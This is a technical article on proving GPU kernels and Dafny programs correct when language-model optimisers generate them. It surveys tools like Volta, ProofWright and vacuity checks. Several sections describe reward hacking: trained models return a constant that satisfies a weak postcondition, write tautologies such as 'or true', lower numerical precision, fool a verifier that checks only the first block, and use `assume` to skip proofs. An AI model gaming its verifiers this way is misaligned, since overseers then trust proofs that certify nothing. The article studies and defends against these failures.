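A general-purpose solver does not do this well. Driscoll and colleagues gave the same formulas to Z3, a widely used SMT solver, one output at a time. It handled all 18 comparisons that had no exponentials, but stopped without an answer on the three FlashAttention variants after about three seconds. When they added the rule that exp(x) · exp(y) = exp(x + y), it ran for more than five minutes and still stopped without an answer.

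For programs built from addition, multiplication and exponentials, the method is sound and complete over the real numbers. This is possible despite Rice's theorem because Volta accepts only programs whose threads reduce to a fixed list of steps.

### What Volta proved and rejected

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on GPU kernels written by people, compilers and language models. The times below include both the symbolic runs and the comparison of formulas, all on a single processor core.

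| Optimised GPU kernels | Result | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of FlashAttention | Equivalent to a simple single-threaded program | 158 to 163 seconds |
| Six matrix multiplications from a tutorial | Equivalent to the tutorial's first version | 121 to 129 seconds |
| One convolution written by a language model | Equivalent to a simple reference | 46 seconds |
| Three matrix multiplications by Claude Code | Equivalent to the tutorial's first version, adapted | 42 to 53 seconds |
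| Three matrix multiplications from the TileLang compiler | Equivalent to unoptimised versions | 4 to 79 seconds |
| Six versions of a sum from an Nvidia tutorial | Three equivalent, three rejected for data races | Under 0.01 seconds |

The convolution is the example closest to what an optimisation loop produces. Stanford researchers had a language model improve it over 13 rounds, until it ran at 179.9% of PyTorch's speed. The optimised code is structured very differently from the reference. It turns the convolution into a matrix multiplication, calculates some values in advance and overlaps copying with arithmetic. Its threads execute over 100,000 synchronisation operations, while the reference has none.

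The three rejected programs come from a well-known tutorial by Mark Harris of Nvidia. They skip some barriers, on the assumption that threads in groups of 32 always run in lockstep. Nvidia later withdrew that guarantee, so code that once worked now contains a race. The programs would have passed a test on the hardware of the time, and might still pass on some chips today.

While checking the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues also found that a program can read past the end of an array in shared memory without crashing. On the chips they tried, the read returned zeros. Volta reported the error, but Nvidia's own error-detection tool did not. An optimiser rewarded for speed might well drop the bounds check that prevents such reads, since the tests would not penalise it.

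Volta would also have caught GPT-5.5's false ReLU, because its output formula would be x and the reference's would be max(x, 0).

### Which programs Volta can compare

Volta requires the number of threads, the size of every array, every branch and every memory address to be known in advance. Loops can then be unrolled completely. If a program breaks one of these conditions, Volta stops with an error.

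These conditions suit neural networks better than other software. The data changes from run to run, but its dimensions usually don't, and programmers already write separate GPU kernels for particular sizes. Sorting doesn't meet them, because each comparison decides what the program does next. The same problem rules out the routines that pick the k largest numbers, which some language models use to choose the parts of the network that process each word. A survey cited by Driscoll and colleagues found that memory accesses didn't depend on data or branches in 59.5% of 2,770 GPU programs.

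Volta doesn't support square roots, which normalisation layers need, or trigonometric functions. It also doesn't support newer Nvidia chips' instructions for copying data asynchronously. The proof of completeness doesn't cover nested exponentials, which occur when one softmax feeds another.

Volta compares the two programs block by block, so it can't check an optimisation that changes how the work is divided between blocks. In their experiments, Driscoll and colleagues also compared only the first block of each program and assumed that the rest behave in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary code but unsafe if the candidates come from an optimiser that exploits its evaluator, because a candidate can read its own block number. It could compute a correct ReLU in the first block and return the input unchanged in all the others. This candidate would pass both KernelBench's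 tests, whose inputs are never negative, and Volta's check, which compares only the first block.

Checking every block would close this gap but take much longer. The tutorial's matrix multiplication uses 4,096 blocks, which would take about six days on one core at about two minutes each. Because the blocks are independent, the 128-core machine from the experiments could check them all in a little over an hour if it had enough memory. Both totals are estimates calculated from the published times. Even an hour is too slow for checking every candidate, but it is practical for the final winner.

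### Other routes to equivalence

Mirage, a superoptimiser for neural-network operations that Mengdi Wu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the full proof with random tests whose error rate has a mathematical bound. In the simplest case, both programs compute polynomials. The test uses random whole numbers below a large prime p as inputs and does all arithmetic modulo p, so there is no rounding. If the two polynomials differ and have degree at most d, the probability that they agree at a random point is at most d/p.

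If d is 10 and p is about two billion, a wrong candidate has less than a one in 200 million chance of passing. Even if a loop submits a million wrong candidates, the chance that any of them passes is at most 0.5%, and testing each at a second random point reduces that bound to about 2 in 100 billion. KernelBench's random inputs offer no such guarantee, because its tests allow a tolerance and its candidates can branch. Mirage's programs contain only certain algebraic operations, so they cannot treat test inputs differently from other inputs. The test must still draw its random numbers after the candidate is final. For exponentials, Mirage needs a more elaborate test, which has no proof of soundness according to Driscoll and colleagues.

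*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes a tool from the start-up Gimlet Labs that compares programs at a higher level than Volta. It accepts programs written in PyTorch or Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python. It reduces the two programs being compared to formulas about single numbers and gives these to Z3. On KernelBench Level 1, the benchmark's 100 simplest tasks, it proved 16 optimised GPU kernels equivalent to their references and confirmed bugs in two others that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a constant with too few digits, which caused an error about 100 times smaller than the usual tolerance. Few users would notice that error, but it shows how much more sensitive a proof is than a test. The tool works only on programs without loops.

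Language models can also write the proofs. In *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025), a model adds annotations to CUDA code for VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs. VerCors uses permissions to rule out data races. Each memory location has a total permission of 1 that threads can divide. A thread needs some fraction of it to read the location and all of it to write, so no thread can write to a location while another is reading or writing it. The model's annotations must state how the threads share these permissions, and VerCors rejects the annotations if it can't verify that the sharing follows these rules.

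ProofWright proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the Level 1 programs, with an average overhead of about three minutes per program. A sigmoid function written by GPT-4.1 was among the programs that failed. It had passed repeated tests, but several threads wrote to the same location whenever the input length was not a multiple of four.

Equivalence was much harder, and ProofWright established it for only 14% of the programs, all of which process each number separately. Part of the difficulty is that the proof depends on several translations. A conventional tool turns the PyTorch reference into a definition in Rocq, a proof assistant. A language model then writes a second definition meant to describe the CUDA program, proves that the two definitions agree, and converts its definition into annotations that VerCors can check against the code. Chatterjee and colleagues checked that last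 conversion by hand.

Seven months later, Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, reported verified programs for all 100 Level 1 tasks, written almost entirely by language-model agents. This is a big improvement on 14%, but ProofWright checks existing CUDA code, while these agents wrote the program and its proof together in Kuiper, a framework for verified GPU programming. Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues (2026), in *Kuiper*, found that programs written in the framework ran as fast as handwritten CUDA and could compete with Nvidia's own library. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) points out that Kuiper doesn't rule out deadlocks and that its users have to prove the final, fully optimised program correct. The thesis proposes starting from a simple program and transforming it in steps, so that users have less to prove.

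### What real numbers hide

Volta, ProofWright and Gimlet's tool all model values as exact real numbers, although chips round their results. Driscoll and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that compilers and programmers already treat the data as real numbers when they optimise neural networks, and that a checker requiring identical rounding would reject most fast GPU kernels.

But reasoning over the real numbers can hide overflow, as the softmax example shows. The maximum M cancels out of the formulas, so subtracting it makes no difference there. It can matter in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the largest finite number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, less than exp(89). If x₀ is 100, the ordinary version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number", meaning an undefined result), while the online version returns the right answer.

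In the experiments, the optimised program was more robust than its reference. But equivalence is symmetric, so Volta would also accept a candidate that removed the maximum from a robust reference to save time. The tests would accept it too if their inputs were small.

Volta cannot see lowered numerical precision either, which was the most common exploit in Nvidia's count of rejected submissions. By Driscoll and colleagues' own description, conversions between number formats of different widths are "modeled as the identity", meaning that they change nothing. A candidate could therefore round its inputs to 16 bits, do the fast arithmetic and convert the result back to 32 bits, and its formula would be exactly the same as the reference's. (This is an inference from how the model works. Driscoll and colleagues did not report testing such a candidate.)

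The same caution applies to the language model's convolution, which gets part of its speed from tensor cores. These units multiply matrices quickly but generally take their inputs at reduced precision. The proof shows that the algebra is right, but not how much of the 179.9% came from better code and how much from less precise arithmetic.

One remedy would be to keep the proof over real numbers and check number formats separately. PTX instructions specify their number formats, so a tool could list every conversion to a narrower format and reject any that the task does not allow. This check would catch lowered precision but not the missing maximum.

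### Requiring equality to the last bit

The other remedy is to include the rounding in the proof. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) did this for 32-bit floating-point numbers, using Lean to prove equivalence and VerCors to prove safety. One fixed translator turns the PyTorch reference into a Lean specification and another does the same for the CUDA program, whereas ProofWright relies on a language model to translate the code.

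For each task, a language model writes the CUDA program and its VerCors annotations. An SMT solver then tries to prove that the program meets the specification. If the solver fails, a second agent has 300 seconds to write a proof in Lean or explain why the two programs differ. Any failure goes back to the first agent, which has up to five attempts.

Browne and colleagues ran the system with GPT-5.6 Terra and with Claude Opus 5 on 30 KernelBench problems.

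| Problems proved | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 18 | 30 |
| Free of data races and memory errors | 23 | 23 |
| Both in the same attempt | 11 | 22 |

The last row matters most. The translator assumes that the CUDA program has no races and rewrites its parallel threads as a sequence of steps. If the program does have races, the equivalence proof is about a different program from the one that will run.

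Problems that combined a matrix multiplication with further operations were the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed both proofs for three of the seven, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so for none. Both models struggled to prove safety for these problems because the annotations have to describe complicated memory access patterns. The results come from one run per model, and Browne and colleagues chose only problems that their translators could handle, so the success rates are weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

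The system rejected some programs over differences that few testers would look for:

- GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate version of the exponential function for one task. The system treats this as a separate function, so the proof failed, and the model switched back to the standard one. This is a small case of lowered precision, and Volta's model would probably have missed it.
- Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned 0 for numbers below zero and left everything else unchanged. Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which does not count as below zero. The program returned it unchanged, while the reference returned ordinary zero. The model later found a version that passed.
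- GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax found the largest input with a library function that ignores NaN, while the reference's maximum becomes NaN if any input is. The system rejected all five attempts.

The first rejection is clearly useful. The second is correct but rarely matters, because the two zeros compare as equal and give different results only in unusual operations, such as dividing by them.

The third is more doubtful. The two maxima do differ, as Browne and colleagues say. But if a row contains a NaN, its exponential is also NaN, and so is the sum that every output is divided by. Both programs should therefore return only NaN. The proof can't use this fact because the system treats the exponential as an unknown function and assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. So the system may have rejected a program whose final outputs matched the reference's.

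Browne and colleagues leave the exponential uninterpreted because the floating-point standard doesn't specify how chips must round it. Their proofs therefore hold for every possible exponential and don't depend on a particular chip. They apply to real runs if the reference and the candidate use the same exponential function, which is likely on a single device but not across different devices. The proofs also rely on the SMT solver's answers, which Lean does not recheck.

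Leaving the exponential uninterpreted also rules out most algebra. The system can't use the rule exp(x) · exp(y) = exp(x + y), which is not exactly true after rounding. It therefore could not prove that online softmax is equivalent to ordinary softmax, an example Volta handles easily.

### Reordering and error bounds

Requiring bit-for-bit equality rules out many of the optimisations that make GPU kernels fast, because they reorder additions and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

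Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A fast program may split the sum between many threads and add up their partial results, or pass it to a tensor core that adds several products at once. Either method changes the order of the additions, and usually the last few bits of the result. Some optimisations leave the result unchanged, such as giving each entry to its own thread or loading the data in tiles, as long as each entry's products are still added in the original order. Browne and colleagues say they were not trying to produce fast GPU kernels.

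The required order is also somewhat arbitrary. The specification of a matrix product adds the terms one after another, but PyTorch doesn't guarantee this order. On a graphics processor, it calls library routines that may divide the sum in whatever way is fastest. PyTorch's own output could therefore fail a specification meant to describe it. Nvidia's compiler can also cause a mismatch because, by default, it merges a multiplication and the addition after it into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. This can change the last bit even if the source code matches the specification exactly.

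A proved error bound would allow reordering while limiting the loss of precision. If a program computes a sum of n products entirely in 32-bit arithmetic, its error is at most about n × 0.00000006 × S, where S is the sum of the products' absolute values. This standard result holds for any order of additions, provided no number is too large or too small for the format. With 4,096 products, the error is at most about 0.00024 × S, so two such programs can differ by at most about 0.00049 × S.

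Now suppose that the specification allows a difference of 0.0005 × S. Every reordering in 32-bit arithmetic stays within that limit, but a program that first rounds its inputs to 16 bits can exceed it. If every input is 1 + 1/2048, the 16-bit format rounds each one down to 1, and the program returns 4,096 when the right answer is almost exactly 4,100. The difference is about 0.00098 × S, nearly twice what the specification allows.

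This would give an optimisation loop enough freedom without rewarding lowered precision. For a program that only reorders a sum, the proof could be fairly simple. A tool like Volta would show that the formulas match over the real numbers, a check of the number formats would confirm that every step uses 32 bits, and the standard result would give the bound.

Driscoll and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds give little useful information, because reordering can cause huge errors on contrived inputs. They have a point for long calculations, because the provable difference grows with the number of terms. At 8,192 terms it reaches 0.00098 × S, the same as the error from 16-bit inputs. Beyond that, no single tolerance can accept every order of addition and still reject the less precise program. A specification for longer sums would have to restrict the order of addition, for example by requiring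 the program to add in pairs, or state which number formats the program may use.

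## How optimisers satisfy a specification without doing the task

Equivalence checking needs a reference program, and many tasks don't have one. Somebody must then write the specification from a description in ordinary language, and may leave out a requirement. A verifier can't detect the omission, because it checks programs only against the specification as written. An optimisation loop can easily exploit the omission, because a program that meets fewer requirements is easier to write and gets the same score.

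### A constant that passes the proof

The clearest published case comes from Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny programmers write preconditions after the keyword `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. The verifier turns the program into proof obligations and passes them to the SMT solver Z3.

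The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7 billion parameters. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of Python programming problems that language models had translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained a description in English, a specification and an empty method for the model to fill in. There were 618 tasks for training and 265 for evaluation. During training the model wrote eight programs for each task, and reinforcement learning made the kinds of output that earned higher rewards more likely:

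- 1 for a program that compiled and that Dafny could prove correct
- 0.1 for a program that compiled but that Dafny could not prove correct
- 0 for anything else

A program also earned nothing if it changed the preconditions or postconditions, or if it contained statements that switch off the proof.

The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 steps. Given the partial credit for compiling, this means that Dafny accepted between 53% and 58% of the programs. Tan then read the answers to five held-out tasks, which the training software had logged at every checkpoint. One of them, Cowbell Packing, ended up like this (with some names changed for readability):

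```
method PackCowbells(n: int, k: int, sizes: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, sizes)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The model wrote only the line between the braces. The task appears to come from a programming contest problem about finding the smallest box size that lets k boxes hold n cowbells, with at most two in each box. A full postcondition would require that the cowbells fit into k boxes of size `result` and don't fit into k boxes of any smaller size. The actual postcondition requires only that `result` isn't negative, so zero passes for every input.

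In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification contained the answer (again with some names changed):

```
function RemainingFarmArea(width: int, length: int): int
  requires ValidFarmDimensions(width, length)
{
  width * length - width - length + 1
}

method FindArea(width: int, length: int) returns (result: int)
  requires ValidFarmDimensions(width, length)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(width, length)
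  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(width, length);
}
```

Again, the model wrote only the last line of code.

Tan calls both of these specification hacking, but the cowbell program is wrong, whereas the farm program is right for every permitted input, provided that the formula is right. Anyone who just needs the area could use the farm program. It fails only as training, because the model earns full reward for copying a name from the prompt. GPU kernels that call an existing library routine raise the same issue.

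Dafny partly addresses leaked answers by letting programmers mark a helper as a ghost function, which specifications may use but running code may not call. The model can still read the formula and retype it, and in the farm example there is hardly any other code to write.

Tan also defines a stricter measure of success, under which a program counts as a hack if Dafny accepts it only because the program changed the specification or disabled the proof. Neither program did that, so both would count as strict successes. The measure checks only for tampering, so it misses specifications that were weak from the start.

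Five tasks are less than 2% of the held-out set, too few to show how much of the rise to 0.581 came from weak specifications. Some of the rise was probably ordinary learning, since a model that scores near zero at the start first has to learn Dafny's syntax. But Tan found that most accepted answers in the log were very short, and that the model's answers to each task changed little from one checkpoint to the next.

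### How many of the tasks were flawed

Tan took the tasks from a larger collection that Tan had worked on with other researchers, described in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Vericoding is the paper's term for generating verified code from a formal specification. The collection has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), many of them written or translated by language models.

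Bursuc and colleagues checked quality by reading five randomly chosen solutions for each combination of language and source, just over 100 programs in all. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. They looked only at tasks that a model had solved, which probably inflates the share of weak specifications, because weak ones are easier to satisfy.

They point out that the flawed specifications are still valid tasks, "just different tasks than originally intended". That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model can write proofs. The flaws are a bigger problem if the specification supplies the reward, because training then teaches the model to do the unintended task.

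The first training run may have included even worse tasks. Its 618 training tasks and 265 held-out tasks add up to 883, the number of Dafny tasks that Bursuc and colleagues generated from APPS before their quality checks removed 206. The match suggests that Tan used the unchecked set.

For the next run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the checked benchmark from 0 to 3 on three scales: how difficult the task was, how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Tan then removed tasks that were too easy, had unfaithful specifications or gave away too much of the solution, which left 1,149. Only 29% of the APPS tasks remained, compared with 58% of the others.

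A new run with a model of the same size on the filtered tasks went much worse. The held-out reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 after 120 steps and fell to 0.097 by the final checkpoint, after 150 steps. As before, the reward gave 0.1 for code that only compiled, so a model could score 0.097 without a single program passing the verifier. Tan's abstract nevertheless describes this figure as a verified pass rate of 9.7%.

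Tan interprets the lower scores as a sign that the filtered tasks give a stricter, more meaningful reward. A stricter reward may explain the lower peak, but not why the same run later lost more than half of its reward on the same held-out tasks. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model had not simply memorised the training tasks. Sparse rewards may have contributed, because the model learns little from a task when every attempt gets the same reward.

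The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure how much the first model had gamed its evaluation either, because the two runs used different held-out tasks and output formats, and the filter removed easy tasks as well as flawed ones. Testing the first model on the filtered tasks would have been more informative, but Tan's summary of the results has no figure for this.

In a later run, a model with 30 billion parameters found a proof for 31.1% of the held-out tasks within four attempts, using the verifier's error messages to revise its programs. The result is encouraging, but Tan had also changed the training software and the reward, so it can't be credited to the filtering or any other single change.

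### When the model writes the specification

An optimiser has even more freedom if it writes the specification itself. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, gave models Dafny programs without specifications and trained them to add preconditions, postconditions and invariants. At first the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and whether Dafny could prove that the program met its new specification. The models learned to leave out anything hard to prove and to add postconditions such as these:

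```
ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures |rpn| >= 0 ==> true
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |rpn| ==> rpn[i].Number? || true
```

The last one looks like a claim about every entry in the list `rpn`, but "or true" makes it hold for any list.

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for each program. Dafny can check this by proving two implications:

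> reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
>
> reference precondition and new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition

The new specification must cover every input that the reference specification covers and guarantee at least as much about the output. A postcondition such as `"abc" == "abc"` fails the second requirement because it is true whatever the output is.

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | Accepted by Dafny | At least as strong as the reference |
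|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Then rewarded for acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Then rewarded for strength as well | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding acceptance alone raised the acceptance rate by almost 30 percentage points but barely improved the specifications. Adding the extra reward lowered the acceptance rate somewhat but produced many more strong specifications.

Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures of a smaller model. They classified 60 specifications as weak, 51 as impossible for Dafny to prove and 4 as trivial, such as `ensures true`. They conclude that trivial specifications are not the model's main limitation. However, the model had already trained with the reward for strength, which penalises trivial specifications, so the result doesn't show how often an optimiser would write them without that reward. It suggests that a reward can mostly eliminate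 trivial specifications and still leave many weak ones, which are harder to spot.

Even the count of 60 is uncertain. It includes cases where the comparison failed to parse, and it depends on Claude's references being correct. In one published example, the reference for a program that processes weather data requires every value to be at least −273.15, which makes sense for temperatures in Celsius but permits a humidity of −200. The model's specification required humidity and pressure to be at least zero, which is clearly more sensible, but it failed the comparison because that rule excludes inputs the reference permits.

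### Accepted programs with no postcondition

Weak specifications can also pass verification when the model has not been trained to exploit them. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a method published by Yue Chen Li and colleagues in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler then converts it to Python. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three sets of coding exercises.

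| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, share with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Of those, share bound to a specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Each program in the last row has a postcondition that refers to a definition in its separate specification file. On HumanEval, almost 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved some things about them, such as that they terminate and never read past the end of an array, but not that they return the right answer.

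The prompt probably explains most of this. The example Li and colleagues gave the model has a method with no postcondition and a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The model imitated this example. Vempaty and colleagues say the fault lies in using the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. They tested only one model and did not try other prompts, so the figures don't show how often language models omit postconditions in general.

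Most of the programs also worked, as 92.6% of those generated on HumanEval passed the basic tests. That evidence comes from testing, so someone who read only the 99.1% figure would wrongly think that proofs had replaced tests.

### Checks on the specification

Several checks can find a faulty specification before a search uses it. The table applies four of them to the task of returning m, the largest element of a list a. The postcondition should use `Largest(a, m)`, which is defined in the specification file. The answers come from reasoning about how the checks work, not from an experiment.

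| Faulty specification | Does a reference check catch it? | Do right and wrong outputs? | Does a vacuity test? | Does an equivalence proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| m ≥ 0, without using `Largest` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `Largest(a, m)` means "true" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `Largest(a, m)` means "m is at least as large as every element" | No | Only if a wrong output is too large | No | Yes |
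| `Largest(a, m)` is right, but no input meets the precondition | No | No | Yes | No |
| `Largest(a, m)` means "m is 0", and the program returns 0 | No | Yes | No | No |

#### Referring to the stated specification

The check that takes the least compute examines the text of the program. Vempaty and colleagues' version requires at least one postcondition that names something from the specification file. It takes less than 10 milliseconds and needs no solver. It catches missing postconditions and would have rejected the cowbell task's `result >= 0`.

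The check also rejects some good specifications. For example, a method that doubles a number might have the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is complete but refers to nothing from a separate file. And an optimiser could pass the check without proving anything useful by writing `Largest(a, m) || true`, the same trick that Yan and colleagues' models learned.

Vempaty and colleagues built this check into VCG, their own system, in which several language-model agents write the specification, the program and the proof. VCG accepts a component only if it passes both Dafny and the reference check. They then ran the programs in which every component had passed on hidden tests:

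| Problems | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust, 208 short exercises | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| 687 LeetCode problems in Rust | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures, but some may have come from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that passes test data to the program, or in the expected answers. Vempaty and colleagues did not work out how many failures had each cause. Their results also come from their own system and a single model, so another pipeline could have a very different failure rate.

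#### Running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs

A postcondition can be tested like a program. The LeetCode problems in Rust come from VeriContest, a benchmark that Zhiyuan Xie and colleagues published in 2026. VeriContest includes a check called Post2Exe. According to Vempaty and colleagues, Post2Exe compiles the postcondition into a program and checks that it accepts known correct outputs and rejects known incorrect ones.

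If a function should return the largest element m of a list, a good postcondition for [5, 3, 7] accepts 7 and rejects every other output. The postcondition m ≥ 0 is too weak, and testing it on 0 shows this because it accepts 0. The postcondition "m is at least as large as every element" correctly rejects 0 and 3 but wrongly accepts 8, so the wrong outputs used to test a postcondition need to be chosen as carefully as the right ones.

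In VCG's results, 1,316 of the fully verified programs for the LeetCode problems passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of these (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's full set of checks, which includes Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions. More than half of the working programs therefore had specifications that failed at least one check. This may not matter to someone who wants only the finished program, but a loop that keeps the same specification and searches for faster programs could replace a working program with a broken one that the specification also permits.

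Some postconditions are hard to run. For example, checking that cowbells don't fit into any smaller box may require trying a huge number of packings. The check also needs examples with known answers, which must be hidden from a model that writes its own specification. Otherwise the model could write a postcondition that just lists the example outputs, like the C compiler that was really a table of expected results.

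#### Testing for vacuity and contradictory assumptions

A solver can find some faults without any examples. One test is whether the precondition can ever be true. Suppose a programmer wants to require that the first element is smaller than all the others, but writes:

> a[0] < a[i] for every i from 0 to n − 1

For i = 0 the condition becomes a[0] < a[0], which is never true, so no non-empty list meets the precondition. If the precondition also requires n to be at least 1, no list meets it at all. The verifier then accepts every program, including one that returns 0, because there are no permitted inputs on which a program could be wrong.

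A tool can detect a vacuous specification by using the solver to search for an input that satisfies the precondition. If the solver proves that none exists, the specification is vacuous. If it finds one, the precondition can be satisfied but may still be far too narrow. Tan mentions `requires a.Length == 0` as an edit that a model might make to avoid work. This precondition would pass the test because an empty array satisfies it, but trying it on a few ordinary inputs would show that it is too narrow.

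The other test is whether the postcondition can ever be false. If the solver proves that the postcondition holds for every input and output, then it constrains nothing. This test catches `ensures true`, `"abc" == "abc"` and anything that ends in "or true", however complicated the rest is. Vempaty and colleagues report that AxDafny, a system by Blair Breen and colleagues, also looks for missing and trivially true postconditions. The test would not catch `result >= 0`, because a negative result makes it false.

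Both tests can fail to give an answer on complicated formulas, but they are still worth running on collected tasks. Bursuc and colleagues deliberately included some inconsistent specifications in their release so that others could study how to repair them, and training on the full release would reward those too.

#### Proving code and specification equivalent

Verification normally proves that a program's output satisfies the postcondition. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, also require a proof in the opposite direction, that any output satisfying the postcondition is the program's output. Their example is a method that correctly returns the larger of two numbers, but whose only postcondition is that the result is at least a. To test it, they construct a second method, shown here with simpler names:

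```
method CheckSpec(a: int, b: int) returns (guess: int)
{
  guess := *;
  assume guess >= a;
  var actual := Max(a, b);
  assert actual == guess;
}
```

The star gives `guess` an arbitrary value, and the next line assumes only that `guess` satisfies the postcondition. Dafny then has to prove that `guess` equals the output of `Max`. The proof fails because, if a is 1 and b is 2, `guess` could be 5. If the postcondition also required the result to be at least b and to equal one of the two numbers, only one value would be possible and the proof would succeed.

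This is the strongest automatic check against weak postconditions, and it needs neither a reference specification nor examples. But it also rejects specifications that are loose for good reason. If a key appears twice in a sorted list, a search may return either position, and a specification that allows both is fine. Similarly, a specification for a scheduling task should let a loop look for any valid schedule.

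A bigger limitation is that the code and the specification can be wrong in the same way. A program that always returns 0 is equivalent to the postcondition `result == 0`, so a model allowed to write both can pass the check on the cowbell task without packing anything. Contradictory preconditions can also make the check pass, because both directions of the proof then succeed trivially.

Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step where a language model translates the specification back into English and the user confirms that it describes what they wanted. In their experiments, Claude 4 stood in for the user. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 75.81% of the problems in an older benchmark and none in the new one, even with four attempts at each. Newer models may do better, but these 2025 results show that the equivalence requirement was much too hard for models that could already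 write simple verified programs.

#### Human review

A person who knows what the program is for can often spot a bad specification quickly. For example, anyone who read `result >= 0` next to the description of the cowbell problem would see that it is insufficient. The specification may also be much shorter than the program and its proof, so reviewing it is a sensible use of time.

Subtle mistakes are much harder to see, even for experts. Experts wrote the specifications for DafnySynthesis, a small benchmark. Zeng and colleagues report that an earlier analysis found 10% of these specifications wrong, and that their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. Writing specifications is also slow. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists can take about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs.

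Gaps in a specification are easy to miss, and *Re:Form* contains an example. A program searches a square grid for a princess and returns her position as a pair of numbers. *Re:Form* presents its model's specification for this program as strictly stronger than the reference. One postcondition says that if both numbers are −1, there is no princess in the grid. The other says that if neither number is −1, the pair is her position. As printed, the specification doesn't cover pairs in which only one number is −1, so a program could return (−1, 3) for every grid and meet both postconditions.

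Language models can review far more specifications than people can, as Claude did for Tan's filter. Unlike a solver, they can compare the formal text with the English description. But, like the language models that judge GPU kernels, they make mistakes that an optimisation loop can exploit.

### Why the formal text cannot reveal the intention

The postcondition "m is at least as large as every element" is too weak for someone who wants the maximum, but exactly right for someone who wants any upper bound, perhaps to decide how much memory to reserve. Both people would write the same formal text, so a check that uses only that text must return the same verdict for both, and the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Better solvers wouldn't help, because the difference between what the two people want isn't in the text.

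A vacuity test uses only the formal text, so it can catch only faults that almost nobody could want, such as a precondition that no input meets. To catch the cowbell specification, a check needs information from outside that text, such as examples of correct and incorrect box sizes, a trusted reference or a person who knows the problem. Code can also provide this information, but only if its author understood the task. When the same model writes the code and the specification, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

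The optimiser must also be unable to change this information. People who run a loop can fix the specification before the search starts, test it on examples the model never sees, and treat any later change as a new specification that needs the same checks. Fixing the specifications wasn't enough in Tan's first run, because the reward didn't depend on the English description in each prompt, which explained what the program was for.

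## Proof shortcuts and the tools that must be trusted

A verifier can accept a candidate without a proof even if the specification is good and nobody can change it. Verifiers have features that let programmers skip parts of a proof, and an optimisation loop can use these features too. A bug in the verifier, or in the software or hardware underneath it, can also make a proof worthless.

### Features that skip part of a proof

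Programmers have good reasons to leave gaps in a proof. Someone halfway through a long one may want to know whether the rest works before filling in a difficult step. A program may also depend on library code that nobody has verified. Dafny and Verus therefore have an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier treat a claim as fact from that point on. This Dafny method should return an upper bound for a list, but always returns 0:

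```
method UpperBound(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := 0;
  assume forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m;
}
```

Without the last line, Dafny would have to prove that no element is larger than 0, which is false for the list [5]. Suppose K is what the verifier already knows, Q is the postcondition and A is the assumption. The `assume` statement changes the proof obligation from K ⇒ Q to:

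> (K and A) ⇒ Q

Here A is the same as Q, so the obligation holds whatever the program does. The statement `assume false` makes every postcondition provable, as does a precondition that no input meets.

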